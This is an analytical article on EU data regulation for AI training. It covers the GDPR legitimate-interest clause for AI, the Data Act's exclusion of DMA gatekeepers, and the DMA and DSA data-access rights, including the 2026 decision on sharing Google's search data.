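In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest where they need personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that in February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed with the premise but thought the clause unnecessary, and wanted clearer conditions if it stayed. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a Council draft of 15 April rejected the clause outright.

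Five weeks later, a draft of 21 May reopened the question with new language, which Tar and Newman (2026) described in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. In June, Truth on the Market complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that most of what remained of the Commission's reforms had moved into recitals, which are not binding as articles are. The Irish presidency then restored a full article, now numbered 88bis, and the member states approved it on 21 October.

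| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI | Legitimate interest, judged case by case | Article 88c names AI development and operation | Article 88bis does the same |
| Right to object | Company may continue if it shows compelling grounds | Unconditional | The existing right, whatever the legal basis |
| Sensitive data in training sets | No specific exception for AI | Exception for residual data, with safeguards | Exception only for incidental and residual data |
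| Data with names replaced by codes | Usually personal, depending on who holds it | Narrower definition of personal data | Same definition, with a new rule on recipients |

The change in the second row matters most to individuals. The Commission would have let people stop the use of their data for AI without giving a reason. Under the GDPR's existing Article 21, which the Council prefers, they must object on grounds specific to their situation, and the company can refuse if its own grounds are compelling enough. However, the Council's version would extend this right to AI processing on any legal basis, while Article 21 now mainly covers processing based on legitimate interest or public tasks.

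Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that a company may not deliberately collect sensitive data. If it finds such data in its training set, it must delete the data or, where that is technically impossible, keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A company that trains on smartwatch pulse records could not use this exception for unintentionally collected data, because it wants the health data, so it would normally still need explicit consent.

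The rule on recipients could help newcomers more than the AI article does. If a manufacturer replaces drivers' names with codes and keeps the key, the data would not count as personal for a start-up that can't identify anyone, so the start-up would need no legal basis to train on it. Location data will often still count as personal, since a trace that starts at the same house every morning points to whoever lives there, but pump pressures and battery temperatures might not.

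### The case against the clause and the case for it

noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group that Max Schrems leads, calls the Council's text "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans". In noyb's reading, processing in the context of AI would become lawful automatically, including for data that people typed into a social network decades ago and for people who were never customers. The Council's references to objection and to technical measures would change nothing, noyb argues, because both already apply to all processing.

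Cornelißen, by contrast, reads the same text as keeping the balancing test, because the article refers to the GDPR's ordinary ground of legitimate interest, which includes that test. This seems the better reading, although noyb argued in *KI* (2026), its September statement on the leaked draft, that companies would no longer have to weigh the interests in each individual case and that AI would almost always come before people's rights. noyb's worry is still fair, because once the legislator has singled out AI as an interest, companies will argue in court that the balancing is already partly settled in their favour.

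Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia opposed the clause for a different reason, that the GDPR applies to all technologies alike, as Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Latvia also warned of legal fragmentation in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of member states' comments. For example, the new article helps an insurer that sets premiums with a neural network, but not one that applies an actuary's formula to the same customers' data. The customers face at least as much risk from the network, because its calculations are harder to check.

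Spain wanted companies to go on justifying any use of real personal data, and to anonymise it. The education unions, in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), objected that the clause would expose students' and teachers' data to large technology companies. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that objecting has little practical effect once a developer has trained the model, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. This is also true under the present law, and is a good reason to require notice and a waiting period before training, as Meta gave in 2025. The Commission's unconditional right to object would have needed both to be of much use.

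Supporters say that the alternatives to legitimate interest are impractical. The web analytics vendor Sealmetrics argues on its page *AI Act amendments* that a developer who collects billions of web pages can't ask everyone mentioned in them for consent and has no contract with those people. If legitimate interest is the only workable basis, supporters argue, companies need to know that they can use it. Aura Salla, the centre-right MEP who shares responsibility for the file in Parliament, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it permits the use of data. Her Social Democrat counterpart, Marina Kaljurand, doesn't think Europe can become more competitive by eroding fundamental rights.

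The argument that a new article would give companies legal certainty has some merit, but less than its supporters suggest. Regulators already accept AI development as a legitimate interest, and the Cologne court let Meta go ahead with training without any new article. Companies still can't reliably predict the outcome of the balancing test, and a clause that keeps the test wouldn't change that. Detailed guidance, such as the EDPB's on web scraping, probably helps more.

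### Who gains from the clause

Article 88bis would allow companies to process personal data for AI but would not give them any data, so the large platforms would gain most because they already hold the most. noyb makes the same point about Google, Meta and Microsoft, and adds that most EU companies have neither comparable data nor the capital to compete. Even Salla seems to expect American companies to benefit, since she wants to include European data in the trade talks with the United States so that these companies at least pay for it.

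The clause could still help some smaller companies. Legal certainty matters more to a firm of forty people that holds useful customer records but won't risk a fine than to Meta, which can afford to litigate and has already won once. But the clause does little for the start-up from the earlier sections, which has to persuade 3,000 farmers to share their data. Whatever the GDPR allows, the Data Act still requires the start-up to get each farmer's agreement to the training. If hired drivers operate the tractors, the clause may spare it from getting their consent too, which would help a little.

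Developers who scrape the public web gain somewhat more, because they can get the data without anyone's cooperation. The rental company does too, because an article that names AI development as a legitimate interest gives it a better answer when the car manufacturer questions its legal basis, at least for the brake model.

The ePrivacy Directive limits what manufacturers gain from the large stocks of personal data they hold. The Council kept the rule that reading data from a device requires consent. The exceptions Cornelißen lists from its text include security, audience measurement and services the user has asked for, but not AI training. A car maker that wants to upload camera clips to train a driving model would still have to ask the driver. A social network has less need to ask, because its users already sent their posts to its servers when they published them.

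## The exclusion of the largest platforms from receiving data

A user can have a connected product's data sent to almost any company or organisation, large or small, but not to the gatekeepers designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), even if the user wants them to have it. The Commission's 2022 proposal contained this rule, and the final law keeps it with little change, although the platforms' trade association criticised it. The rule stops some of the richest AI developers from using the access right to collect training data, but they can still get sensor data in several other ways and buy models that others have trained on it.

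### Which companies the exclusion covers

The DMA applies to companies that run core platform services, such as search engines, app stores, operating systems, social networks and online marketplaces. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has either an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

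When the Commission proposed the Data Act in February 2022, Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the DMA, so the proposal excluded companies that had not yet been named. In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft. It added Booking in May 2024. Samsung's web browser also met the size thresholds, but the Commission accepted Samsung's argument that the browser was not an important gateway between businesses and their customers. Under those decisions, Samsung, which makes phones, watches, televisions and washing machines, can receive data from other companies' products at a user's request, but Booking, which arranges hotel stays, cannot.

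The exclusion applies to the whole company, not only to the service that led to the designation. Alphabet's designation rests on services such as Google Search and Android, but it also prevents Google's thermostat business and the driverless car company Waymo from receiving data. Recital 36 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) made this explicit by including every legal entity in the same group. The final text of the Data Act omits that sentence. The omission probably changes nothing, because the DMA's definition of an undertaking covers all companies in a group linked by control.

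### What a gatekeeper may not do

Suppose the farmer from the earlier examples wants Microsoft to predict pump failures from the tractor's readings. Under Article 5(2) of the proposal (now Article 5(3)), a gatekeeper such as Microsoft is not an eligible third party, so the farmer cannot require the maker to send it the data. Microsoft may not pay or prompt the farmer to request the transfer or to hand over a copy the farmer has already downloaded, and it may not accept that copy even if the farmer offers it unasked. A start-up that receives the readings at the farmer's request may not pass them to Microsoft either (Article 6(2)(d) in both the proposal and the final Act).

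The ban on accepting downloads applies only to gatekeepers. Other developers may take the file straight from the farmer. Even for gatekeepers, the ban covers only data that the user obtained "pursuant to a request under Article 4(1)", and Article 4(1) applies only where the user cannot get the data directly from the product. A farmer who plugs a laptop into the tractor and copies the readings has made no such request, so the law, read literally, lets the farmer give the file to Microsoft. This could become more common, since products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must offer direct access where that is relevant and technically feasible. A court might close this gap by relying on recital 40 of the final law, which denies gatekeepers access to users' data under the Regulation. The farmer could respond that copying a file from their own machine does not depend on the Regulation.

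The exclusion also covers only data from other users' products. A gatekeeper that owns, rents or leases a connected product is a user, and Article 4 makes no exception for gatekeepers. Amazon can therefore request the data from delivery vans and warehouse machines that it buys from other manufacturers, and can train models on it, subject to the ban on building a competing product and to the drivers' data protection rights. A company that runs thousands of vans can build a useful maintenance dataset without asking customers for data.

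### What stays open to gatekeepers

Under recital 36 of the proposal, third parties could still use a gatekeeper's cloud services, and gatekeepers could still obtain data "through other lawful means". Recital 40 of the final regulation adds that voluntary agreements between gatekeepers and data holders remain possible.

These agreements are of limited use for training, because Article 4(14) still allows the manufacturer to share only what its contract with the user requires. A car maker that builds Google's maps and voice assistant into its cars can send Google the data those services need, because the customer bought a car that includes them. It cannot sell Google the brake readings of its whole fleet for an unrelated model, though it may supply derived data with its customers' agreement.

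The manufacturer therefore decides whether a gatekeeper receives the data. A car maker can choose Google as a partner, but a driver cannot do so against the car maker's wishes. This improves the car maker's bargaining position, since Google cannot threaten to get the data through drivers instead.

A gatekeeper can also obtain device data by buying the manufacturer. In January 2021 Google completed its purchase of Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, for about $2.1 billion. The Commission had approved the deal after Google promised, among other things, that for ten years it would not use European users' health data from the devices for advertising. Merger control can prevent such purchases, though usually for reasons other than data. Amazon gave up its purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 after the Commission objected, mainly because Amazon might have disadvantaged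 rival vacuum cleaners on its marketplace.

### Does the Commission's argument hold?

According to recital 36, gatekeepers have an "unrivalled ability" to acquire data, so including them as recipients is not necessary to achieve the law's objective, and making data holders serve them would be disproportionate.

The claim that the largest platforms have an unrivalled ability to acquire data is true of searches, clicks, purchases and phone locations, but much weaker for the data that the Act covers. Google knows a lot about what farmers search for but almost nothing about the pressure in their hydraulic pumps, and Microsoft has no special access to data on the forces in a robot arm. Both can afford to buy machines, companies or partnerships, but so can Siemens and Bosch, which may receive the data. The claim fits consumer devices better, because Apple, Google and Amazon already sell watches,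 speakers and home devices and collect readings from them.

Whether gatekeepers need to be allowed to receive data depends on the objective. Recital 36 begins with start-ups, small firms and traditional companies that struggle to obtain data. Helping them does not require including Microsoft, Samsung or Siemens, yet the law excludes only Microsoft. The Act also aims to let users decide what happens to data they helped to generate, so a farmer who prefers Microsoft's maintenance service can reasonably complain that the law overrides that decision.

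The claim that including gatekeepers would be disproportionate for data holders is the weakest argument for the exclusion if the burden means work and money. Once a manufacturer has built an interface that serves thousands of repair firms, one more recipient adds little to either. A gatekeeper would also have to pay the same compensation, including a margin, as any other large recipient. Manufacturers instead fear losing their customers to a platform. The fear is legitimate, but the Commission gave it little weight when the competitor was an independent workshop.

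A better argument for the exclusion is that the largest platforms can reach far more users. The access right works one user at a time, so the recipient that can ask the most users will collect the most data. If a start-up emailed 100,000 farmers and 3% agreed to share their readings, it would get data from 3,000 tractors after a good deal of work. A company that controls a phone's operating system could show a similar request to everyone who pairs a phone with a car. If 10 million people saw it and 3% agreed, the company would get data from 300,000 cars with very little work. Without the exclusion, a law meant to spread data more widely could have concentrated it in the largest platforms.

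Recital 40 of the final law comes closer to this argument. It adds that including gatekeepers would probably limit the Act's benefits for small and medium-sized firms, and it links those benefits to the fair distribution of the data's value. The recital doesn't mention gatekeepers' reach, but the ban on paying or prompting users to share data makes most sense as a response to it.

This reasoning is strongest for cars, watches and home devices, whose owners already use a gatekeeper's phone or account many times a day. It is weak for factory machines, because a gatekeeper such as Microsoft would have to persuade a factory's managers much as any other supplier would, though its existing contracts for office software and cloud computing would help.

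### The consumer-choice objection

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, made the main public objection the day after negotiators agreed on the law. In *EU Data Act Deal Limits Consumer Choice and Restricts Data Flows* (2023), it argued that the deal stops people from moving their data to a service of their choice if a gatekeeper runs it. It also argued that a company that refuses a transfer because of the Data Act could breach the GDPR's portability right, and that a gatekeeper might be unable to meet its own portability duty under the DMA.

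The GDPR part of this does not hold under the final text. Article 5(8) and (13) preserve data subjects' rights, and under recital 31, exceptions to the Data Act's access rights should not limit the GDPR's portability right. A driver can still ask her car maker to move her personal data to Google under Article 20 of the GDPR, and the car maker could not refuse just because Google is a gatekeeper.

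The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires a gatekeeper to let its users take data out, while the Data Act restricts what data a gatekeeper can receive. The two could conflict only when someone moves data from one gatekeeper to another and both laws cover that data, as they might for some data from a phone or a voice assistant.

CCIA is right that users lose some choice, and businesses lose the most. A farming company has no GDPR right over its tractor's non-personal readings, so if the maker refuses to share them with Microsoft, the company has no other legal way to make it do so. Private individuals can still use the GDPR's narrower portability right.

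The exclusion can also protect gatekeepers from each other. An Apple Watch owner who wants to try a Google fitness service cannot use the Data Act to send Google a live feed of pulse readings. Smaller competitors such as Garmin can still get the feed, so the owner is not completely locked in, but Apple faces less pressure from one of the few companies large enough to compete with it on phones, watches and health apps together. The exclusion similarly shields a car maker whose voice assistant competes mainly with Google's and Amazon's.

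A narrower rule would keep the ban on paying and prompting users but let a gatekeeper receive data when the user asks without being prompted. This would answer most of CCIA's complaint, but it would be hard to prove who took the initiative. A company that designs a phone's settings menu can make a transfer easy to find and accept without sending a message that an authority would call a prompt. For consumer devices, the full ban is probably justified because most of the alternatives to gatekeepers remain available. The case for the narrower rule is stronger for industrial machines, where the customer is a business that can judge its suppliers.

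Recital 40 answers the objection in two sentences that were not in the Commission's proposal. According to the recital, the access rights increase consumers' choice of services overall, and gatekeepers can still offer their services through voluntary agreements. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A voluntary agreement depends on the manufacturer, and the Commission proposed the law because manufacturers had too much say over the data.

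### The trade objection

The US Chamber of Commerce has objected to the exclusion on trade grounds. The General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization treaty, requires members to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than similar domestic ones in the sectors they have opened. A rule that does not mention nationality can still breach this duty if it puts foreign companies at a competitive disadvantage.

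The list of gatekeepers lends the objection some support. Five of the six companies designated in 2023 were American, and the sixth was Chinese. Booking, also on the list, runs its website from Amsterdam but belongs to an American group. Large European companies that might want machine data, such as Siemens, SAP or Bosch, were not on it.

The EU can reply that the criteria are turnover, market value and number of users, and that a European company that met them would also be excluded. The list looks American because the largest platforms are American. A trade panel would have to decide whether Microsoft and Siemens are similar suppliers when both want to sell maintenance software to a factory. They look rather similar in that market, which makes the exclusion harder for the EU to defend. The difference in treatment is easier to defend in consumer services, where Siemens has no product with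 45 million monthly users. The objection is therefore another reason to doubt the exclusion for industrial data in particular.

### From the leaked draft to the final article

A European Commission draft that leaked in February 2022, before the proposal was officially published, already contained the exclusion, with the same three bans and the same exception for cloud services. In the draft's recital, the Commission called including gatekeepers "unnecessary and disproportionate" without explaining for whom it would be disproportionate. The published proposal added that the burden would be on data holders and placed the argument after a passage on the needs of small firms.

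Other clauses changed more in those weeks. The leaked draft would have barred recipients from using the data to build competing products or competing related services, while the published proposal barred only competing products. The Commission was thus still adjusting how much competition manufacturers would face from small firms, but it had settled on excluding gatekeepers.

| Version | The rule | The reasons given |
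|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, February 2022 | Gatekeepers may not receive the data, solicit it or get it from third parties | Gatekeepers' ability to acquire data |
| Proposal, 23 February 2022 | Same | Adds the burden on data holders and the needs of small firms |
| Council redraft, by November 2022 | Same, in simpler wording that refers to the DMA's designation procedure | Not part of the redrafted article |
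| Parliament's text, 14 March 2023 | Same, in the Commission's wording | Almost word for word as in the proposal |
| Final law, December 2023 | Same, in the Council's wording, now Article 5(3) | Adds benefits for small firms, consumer choice and voluntary agreements |

The Council's change mostly corrected the proposal's wording, which referred to services that the Commission had designated as a gatekeeper. Under the DMA, the Commission designates companies. The European Parliament kept the proposal's wording, but the negotiators chose the Council's.

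### Lobbying on the clause

Companies had several formal chances to object. After the 2021 consultation, the Commission took comments on the finished proposal from 14 March to 13 May 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council and Parliament provisional agreement on EU Data Act including interoperability requirements*. Companies also had money for lobbying. In August 2021, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up declarations in the EU's lobbying register and found that 612 companies and associations together spent more than €97 million a year on lobbying about the EU's digital policies. Ten companies, including Google, Meta (then called Facebook), Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, accounted for almost a third. These figures are self-reported and cover all digital laws, so they indicate the platforms' capacity to lobby, not their effort on the Data Act.

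Whatever that effort was, it had little effect on the article. Even Ireland, where several of the platforms have their European headquarters, commented only mildly on Article 5(2). In the Council of the EU's *Data Act Regulation IE comments on 2nd compromise text* (2022), dated 21 November, Ireland said it was keen to ensure fairness and proportionality in all markets, support for small firms and continued choice for consumers. It left the column for drafting suggestions blank. On other articles it proposed new wording or asked for clearer definitions, so the mildness looks deliberate.

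The governments agreed on their position on 24 March 2023, after the vast majority had backed the sixth compromise text, as Agence Europe's *Member States set out positions for future interinstitutional negotiations on 'Data Act'* reported. On 20 June, a week before the final trilogue, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the ambassadors, listed trade secrets, the national authorities, recipients outside the EU, product safety and the date of application as the five political issues still open. The exclusion of gatekeepers was not among them. The recitals were still under discussion, so the reasons given for the exclusion could change, but there was little room to change the rule itself.

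Reactions to the deal also suggest that the platforms had few allies on this point. Foo (2023), reporting for Reuters, quoted CCIA's complaint that the rules disadvantage large technology companies and so limit consumers' choice. DIGITALEUROPE, which counts Amazon and Google as well as Siemens and Airbus among its members, complained instead that European industry would have to give up "hard-earned data". It had good reason to focus on another issue, since its members were on both sides of the gatekeeper rule. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected that companies could use trade secrets to stop consumers from sharing data, but its quoted criticism did not extend to the gatekeeper rule, which CCIA had presented as a consumer issue.

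The most likely explanation for the clause's survival is that manufacturers, the other powerful lobby, benefited from it. They spent 2023 fighting for the power to withhold trade secrets, and they had no reason to fight a rule that kept Google away from their customers' data. The timing also hurt the platforms, because Parliament and the Council had agreed on the DMA in March 2022 and were unlikely to weaken its approach in the next law. The platforms may also have cared less than their statement suggests, since they could still make deals with manufacturers. This explanation is partly guesswork, because published drafts show which arguments changed the text but not what companies said in private or chose not to ask for.

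### A lab that is not a gatekeeper

An AI company such as Mistral, a French developer of language models, may receive data like any other third party if the Commission has not designated it as a gatekeeper. It can advertise for drivers, pay them to request their cars' records, and train a driving model on those records under the terms it agrees with them. Its wealth affects the price but not its eligibility.

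A lab could become a gatekeeper later if its chatbot gained enough users and the Commission classified the chatbot as a core platform service under the DMA, for example a search engine or a virtual assistant. From then on, the lab could not receive new data from users or manufacturers through the access right. The Data Act contains no rule on data the lab already has. Article 5(3) bans only receiving and soliciting data, so the lab could probably keep the old records for as long as the agreed purpose lasted, along with the models it had trained.

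A lab with 44 million monthly users in the EU can collect car data from anyone who agrees, but it loses that right entirely if it passes the threshold and is designated a gatekeeper. Limiting large recipients gradually, for instance through higher prices, would avoid this sudden loss but would be harder to administer than a list.

### A lab that a gatekeeper partly owns

Ownership matters only if it gives control. The DMA treats two companies as one undertaking when one can exercise decisive influence over the other, a test from EU merger law. Alphabet wholly owns Google DeepMind, so DeepMind clearly cannot receive the data.

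The exclusion is harder to apply when a platform holds only a minority stake in an AI lab. Court filings made public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic without voting rights, well short of control. Microsoft had about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The Commission had concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, and the UK's competition authority found in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. On those facts, both labs could have received data as third parties.

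When the Commission assesses control in merger cases, it considers not only shares but also long-term supply contracts and loans that come with ownership links. A lab that gets most of its computing power from one gatekeeper, owes it money and has sold it a large stake could therefore fall under the exclusion even if the gatekeeper never appoints a director. A car maker could use this argument to refuse such a lab's data requests, though the lab could point to its right to change suppliers.

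A lab that stays independent of its gatekeeper investor must still keep the records from it. But the ban in Article 6(2)(d) covers "the data it receives", and a trained model does not count as that data unless it has memorised some of it. A gatekeeper with a licence to the lab's models can therefore use a driving model trained on thousands of customers' records without seeing any of the records. The proposal's ban on passing on data in derived form might have prevented this, but the final law dropped that ban.

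The same is true if the gatekeeper buys the lab outright. The lab would become part of an excluded company and stop receiving new data, but the gatekeeper would own its model. The lab should not hand over the old records, although the Act does not explain what happens when a recipient becomes part of a gatekeeper. The exclusion thus makes it slower and harder for a gatekeeper to obtain what can be learned from the data, but a gatekeeper with enough money can still buy it.

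### A start-up that trains on a gatekeeper's cloud

The start-up with readings from 3,000 tractors will probably rent its computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell much of the cloud computing in Europe. Both versions of the law allow this. Article 6(2)(d) forbids making the data available to a gatekeeper, and data on a gatekeeper's servers is in a sense available to it, but the recitals treat using a gatekeeper's cloud as permissible.

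Those recitals also forbid a third party to subcontract the service itself to a gatekeeper. At one extreme, the start-up rents a gatekeeper's processors, runs its own training program and encrypts the stored readings, so the gatekeeper supplies only computing power. At the other, the start-up collects the readings, but a gatekeeper's engineers build the model and send the warnings to farmers, so the gatekeeper is providing the service through the start-up.

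Many AI services fall between these cases. Suppose the start-up uploads the readings to a service that adapts one of the gatekeeper's models to them. This is probably still a cloud service if the gatekeeper only carries out the start-up's instructions, keeps no copy and does not use the readings to improve its other models. It is less clear whether the start-up may send each farmer's readings to a gatekeeper's language model and pass on its diagnosis, because the model then provides most of what the farmer is paying for.

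The most useful test is probably whether the gatekeeper can use the readings for its own purposes. A contract that lets it train on customers' inputs would fail that test, even if the start-up accepted the term without reading it. Before uploading readings, the start-up should check that its contract rules out such use and choose a service that lets it delete the readings when a farmer withdraws.

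## User data held by the large platforms themselves

The exclusion of gatekeepers limits the data that the largest platforms may receive, but it does not affect the data they already hold. The Data Act does not oblige any platform to share its users' posts, searches, viewing records or chatbot conversations with a rival. In both the 2022 proposal and the final law, the access right covers only data from connected products and related services, and a social network is neither. A farmer can therefore have a tractor's hydraulic readings sent to a start-up, but the Data Act gives the farmer no right to have Google send the start-up the farmer's searches for a replacement pump.

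Suppose the start-up now wants to build a chatbot that answers farmers' repair questions. It would like to train on posts in farming groups, searches about broken machines and conversations with existing chatbots. Most of the rules that affect such data are in the DMA, but one is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on illegal content and other risks on online services.

### The limit on combining data

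Article 5(2) of the DMA limits what a gatekeeper can do with its own data, though it gives the start-up none. A gatekeeper needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from a designated service, such as Google Search or Instagram, with data from its other services, or uses that data in another service it provides separately. It cannot rely on legitimate interest instead. The Omnibus clause on AI training would not change this, because it amends the GDPR, not Article 5(2).

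How far the article restricts training is uncertain. The Cologne court that let Meta go ahead in 2025 thought that putting posts from two services into one training set did not count as combining data. The separate ban on using data across services seems to fit training better, since a company that trains a stand-alone assistant on Instagram posts is using Instagram data in another service. Meta could argue that the assistant is part of Instagram, or that a finished model no longer contains personal data. The Commission's main enforcement of the article so far concerned advertising. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting the company combine their data.

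### What users and sellers can take with them

Under Article 6(9), a gatekeeper must give its users, and any company they authorise, free and continuous access to the data those users provided or generated on a designated service, including posts and search and viewing histories. This works much like the Data Act's access right, except that another gatekeeper may also receive the data. The start-up could ask farmers to authorise a transfer of their Facebook posts.

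The start-up would not get much text. If 50,000 farmers each sent 200 posts of 40 words, it would have 400 million words, or roughly 530 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, about 28,000 times as many. The farmers' posts could still help to adapt an existing model to the way farmers describe a fault. But the right covers only what the user provided or generated, so farmers' answers would usually arrive without the questions that other group members asked, which would make them of little use.

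Article 6(10) gives similar access to businesses that sell through a gatekeeper. A parts dealer on Amazon can get free, real-time data on its own listings, including what customers viewed and bought, and can authorise the start-up to receive it. Customers must consent before their personal data is shared. The dealer could train a model to predict which parts farmers will order in spring, using only its own sales. Amazon has the data on every listing, although Article 6(2) forbids it to use sellers' non-public data to compete with them.

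Both rights apply only to designated services. A 2025 Commission report on the DMA listed 23 such services, none of them a chatbot. Someone who wants to move years of ChatGPT conversations to a competitor has only the GDPR's portability right. The DMA's rights would apply only if the Commission brought the chatbot under one of the law's existing categories. The Commission asked about AI services in its 2025 consultation on the law's first review, and partly answered the question in its 2026 decision on Google's search data.

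### Google's search data and its one customer

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to share ranking, query, click and view data with rival search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising its users' personal data. Google is the only company with this duty. The data shows what people typed, which results Google displayed and in what order, and which ones they opened. A small search engine rarely receives the same unusual query twice, so it cannot learn from its own users which page answers that query.

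Google began offering a dataset of search queries in March 2024. More than two years later it had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, a trade-press account of the Commission's decision, explains the low demand. Google left out every query that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed identically in the previous 13 months, which removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries. The data was on average 4.5 months old, and a full quarter's data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

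The European Commission (2026) opened formal proceedings on 27 January to specify what Google must do and to settle, among other questions, whether AI chatbot providers are eligible. It published draft measures in April and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. The decision imposes no fine because the procedure is for setting out how to comply, not for ruling on past conduct.

### Is a chatbot a search engine?

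Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, which people use for different purposes than search engines and which cannot handle navigational queries, where someone types a site's name to reach it. The Commission rejected both points. EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the query and the results take. Chatbots can also supply a site's link when asked. A chatbot that looks things up on the web has a component that retrieves and ranks pages as an ordinary search engine does, then passes them to the language model, a step known as grounding.

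The Commission has the better argument on the wording of the definition. It argues on economic grounds that Google's chatbots find web content better than ChatGPT, Claude or Mistral's assistant because Google has the search records. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, similarly argues that Google was turning its monopoly on search data into an advantage in AI. The case for including a chatbot is weaker if it buys all its search results from another company, since it has no ranking system to improve. But an applicant must have documented plans to develop its own search technology, which should exclude companies that don't intend to build any.

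The classification could also require AI companies to share search data if their chatbots are designated as search engines. OpenAI reported that about 120 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025. That is far above the DMA's user threshold, although user numbers alone do not make a company a gatekeeper.

### What a recipient may train

Companies that receive the data may use it only to improve search. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on the decision, rules out using it to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers, advertise or systematically copy Google's results. A chatbot company may therefore use the data to train the components that interpret questions and rank pages, but not the language model that writes the answers.

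In practice these components overlap. Many chatbots use the main language model to turn a question into search queries. Adjusting that model on Google's data would serve the permitted purpose of improving search, but it would also train a general-purpose model. The safe course is to train a separate, smaller model for the task. Before release, a recipient must also check that no model it has trained reproduces the data in a way that exposes users. It must erase the data after 13 months.

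The repair start-up would probably not qualify. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. It has to pass an independent audit before it gets any data, another within six months and one every year. OpenAI and Mistral could plausibly meet these conditions. Microsoft could too, because Article 6(11), unlike the Data Act, does not exclude gatekeepers.

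The price is also lower than in Google's old offer. Google may charge the extra cost of preparing and sending the data plus a capped return, and may add a margin for very large recipients. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value to the buyer, but its own estimates of that value varied enormously, with the highest at more than $20 billion, which suggests that there was no market price to copy.

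### Can anonymised searches still identify people?

The Commission replaced Google's test of whole queries with a test of their parts. Google's method would remove the query "tractor hydraulic pump whines when cold" unless 30 people had typed exactly those words. The new method keeps it if each word has appeared in queries from more than 50 signed-in users and the query is not unusually long. This removes only 10% to 20% of distinct queries. A full name or address counts as one item, so most private individuals' names should not pass the test.

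Google must also delete account identifiers and exact times. It reports location by region, or by country if fewer than 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, language and device type on that day. If there are too few users even at country level, it drops the query.

A combination of common words can still identify one person. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs with code numbers in place of names. Journalists identified a woman from searches about her ailments, her surname and her neighbourhood, because all her searches carried the same code. The new method mostly breaks the link between a person's searches, since recipients see at most three closely related queries together.

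Google told journalists in April that its security team needed less than two hours to link queries to named users under the draft rules. The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers, removed the safeguards that recipients must have, and chosen worst cases. The Commission's own experts had a language model propose groups of queries that might come from the same person, then reviewed the five most sensitive of 30,000 by hand and found that none directly identified anyone.

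Neither test is conclusive. Google's test shows little about the risk to an ordinary user, but worst cases matter for privacy, and five groups are a small sample. The experts' report also gave the success rate for linking very similar queries as 20%, when the correct figure was about 50%. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, commented on the draft in May that similar measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances, and asked the Commission to monitor their practical effect closely. After the consultation, the Commission raised the minimum group size to 1,000 users.

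Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September and, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), also asked the court to suspend the order. An appeal does not itself suspend a Commission decision, so unless the court grants the request, Google must start sharing in January 2027, the date given in the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

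### Researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher can obtain internal data from them, for example on how a recommender system ranked posts, if the national regulator approves the request. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish the results free of charge. The project must study systemic risks, such as disinformation or harm to minors, or the measures against them. This route opened in practice on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Article 40(12) separately gives researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, access to publicly accessible data on these platforms.

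A university could use these rules to train a model that detects networks of fake accounts. The start-up cannot use them because it has a commercial interest, and a university that gave it the data would go beyond the approved purpose. Even researchers who qualify have had trouble getting data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

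### Taking business data out of a cloud

Businesses also store a great deal of data in the platforms' clouds, and the Data Act does apply to that data. Chapter VI, already in the 2022 proposal, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching. Under Article 25 of the final law, the contract may require at most two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, the provider may not charge for switching. Customers can take their exportable data, which Article 2(38) defines as the inputs and outputs of their use of the service and the related metadata, excluding the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property.

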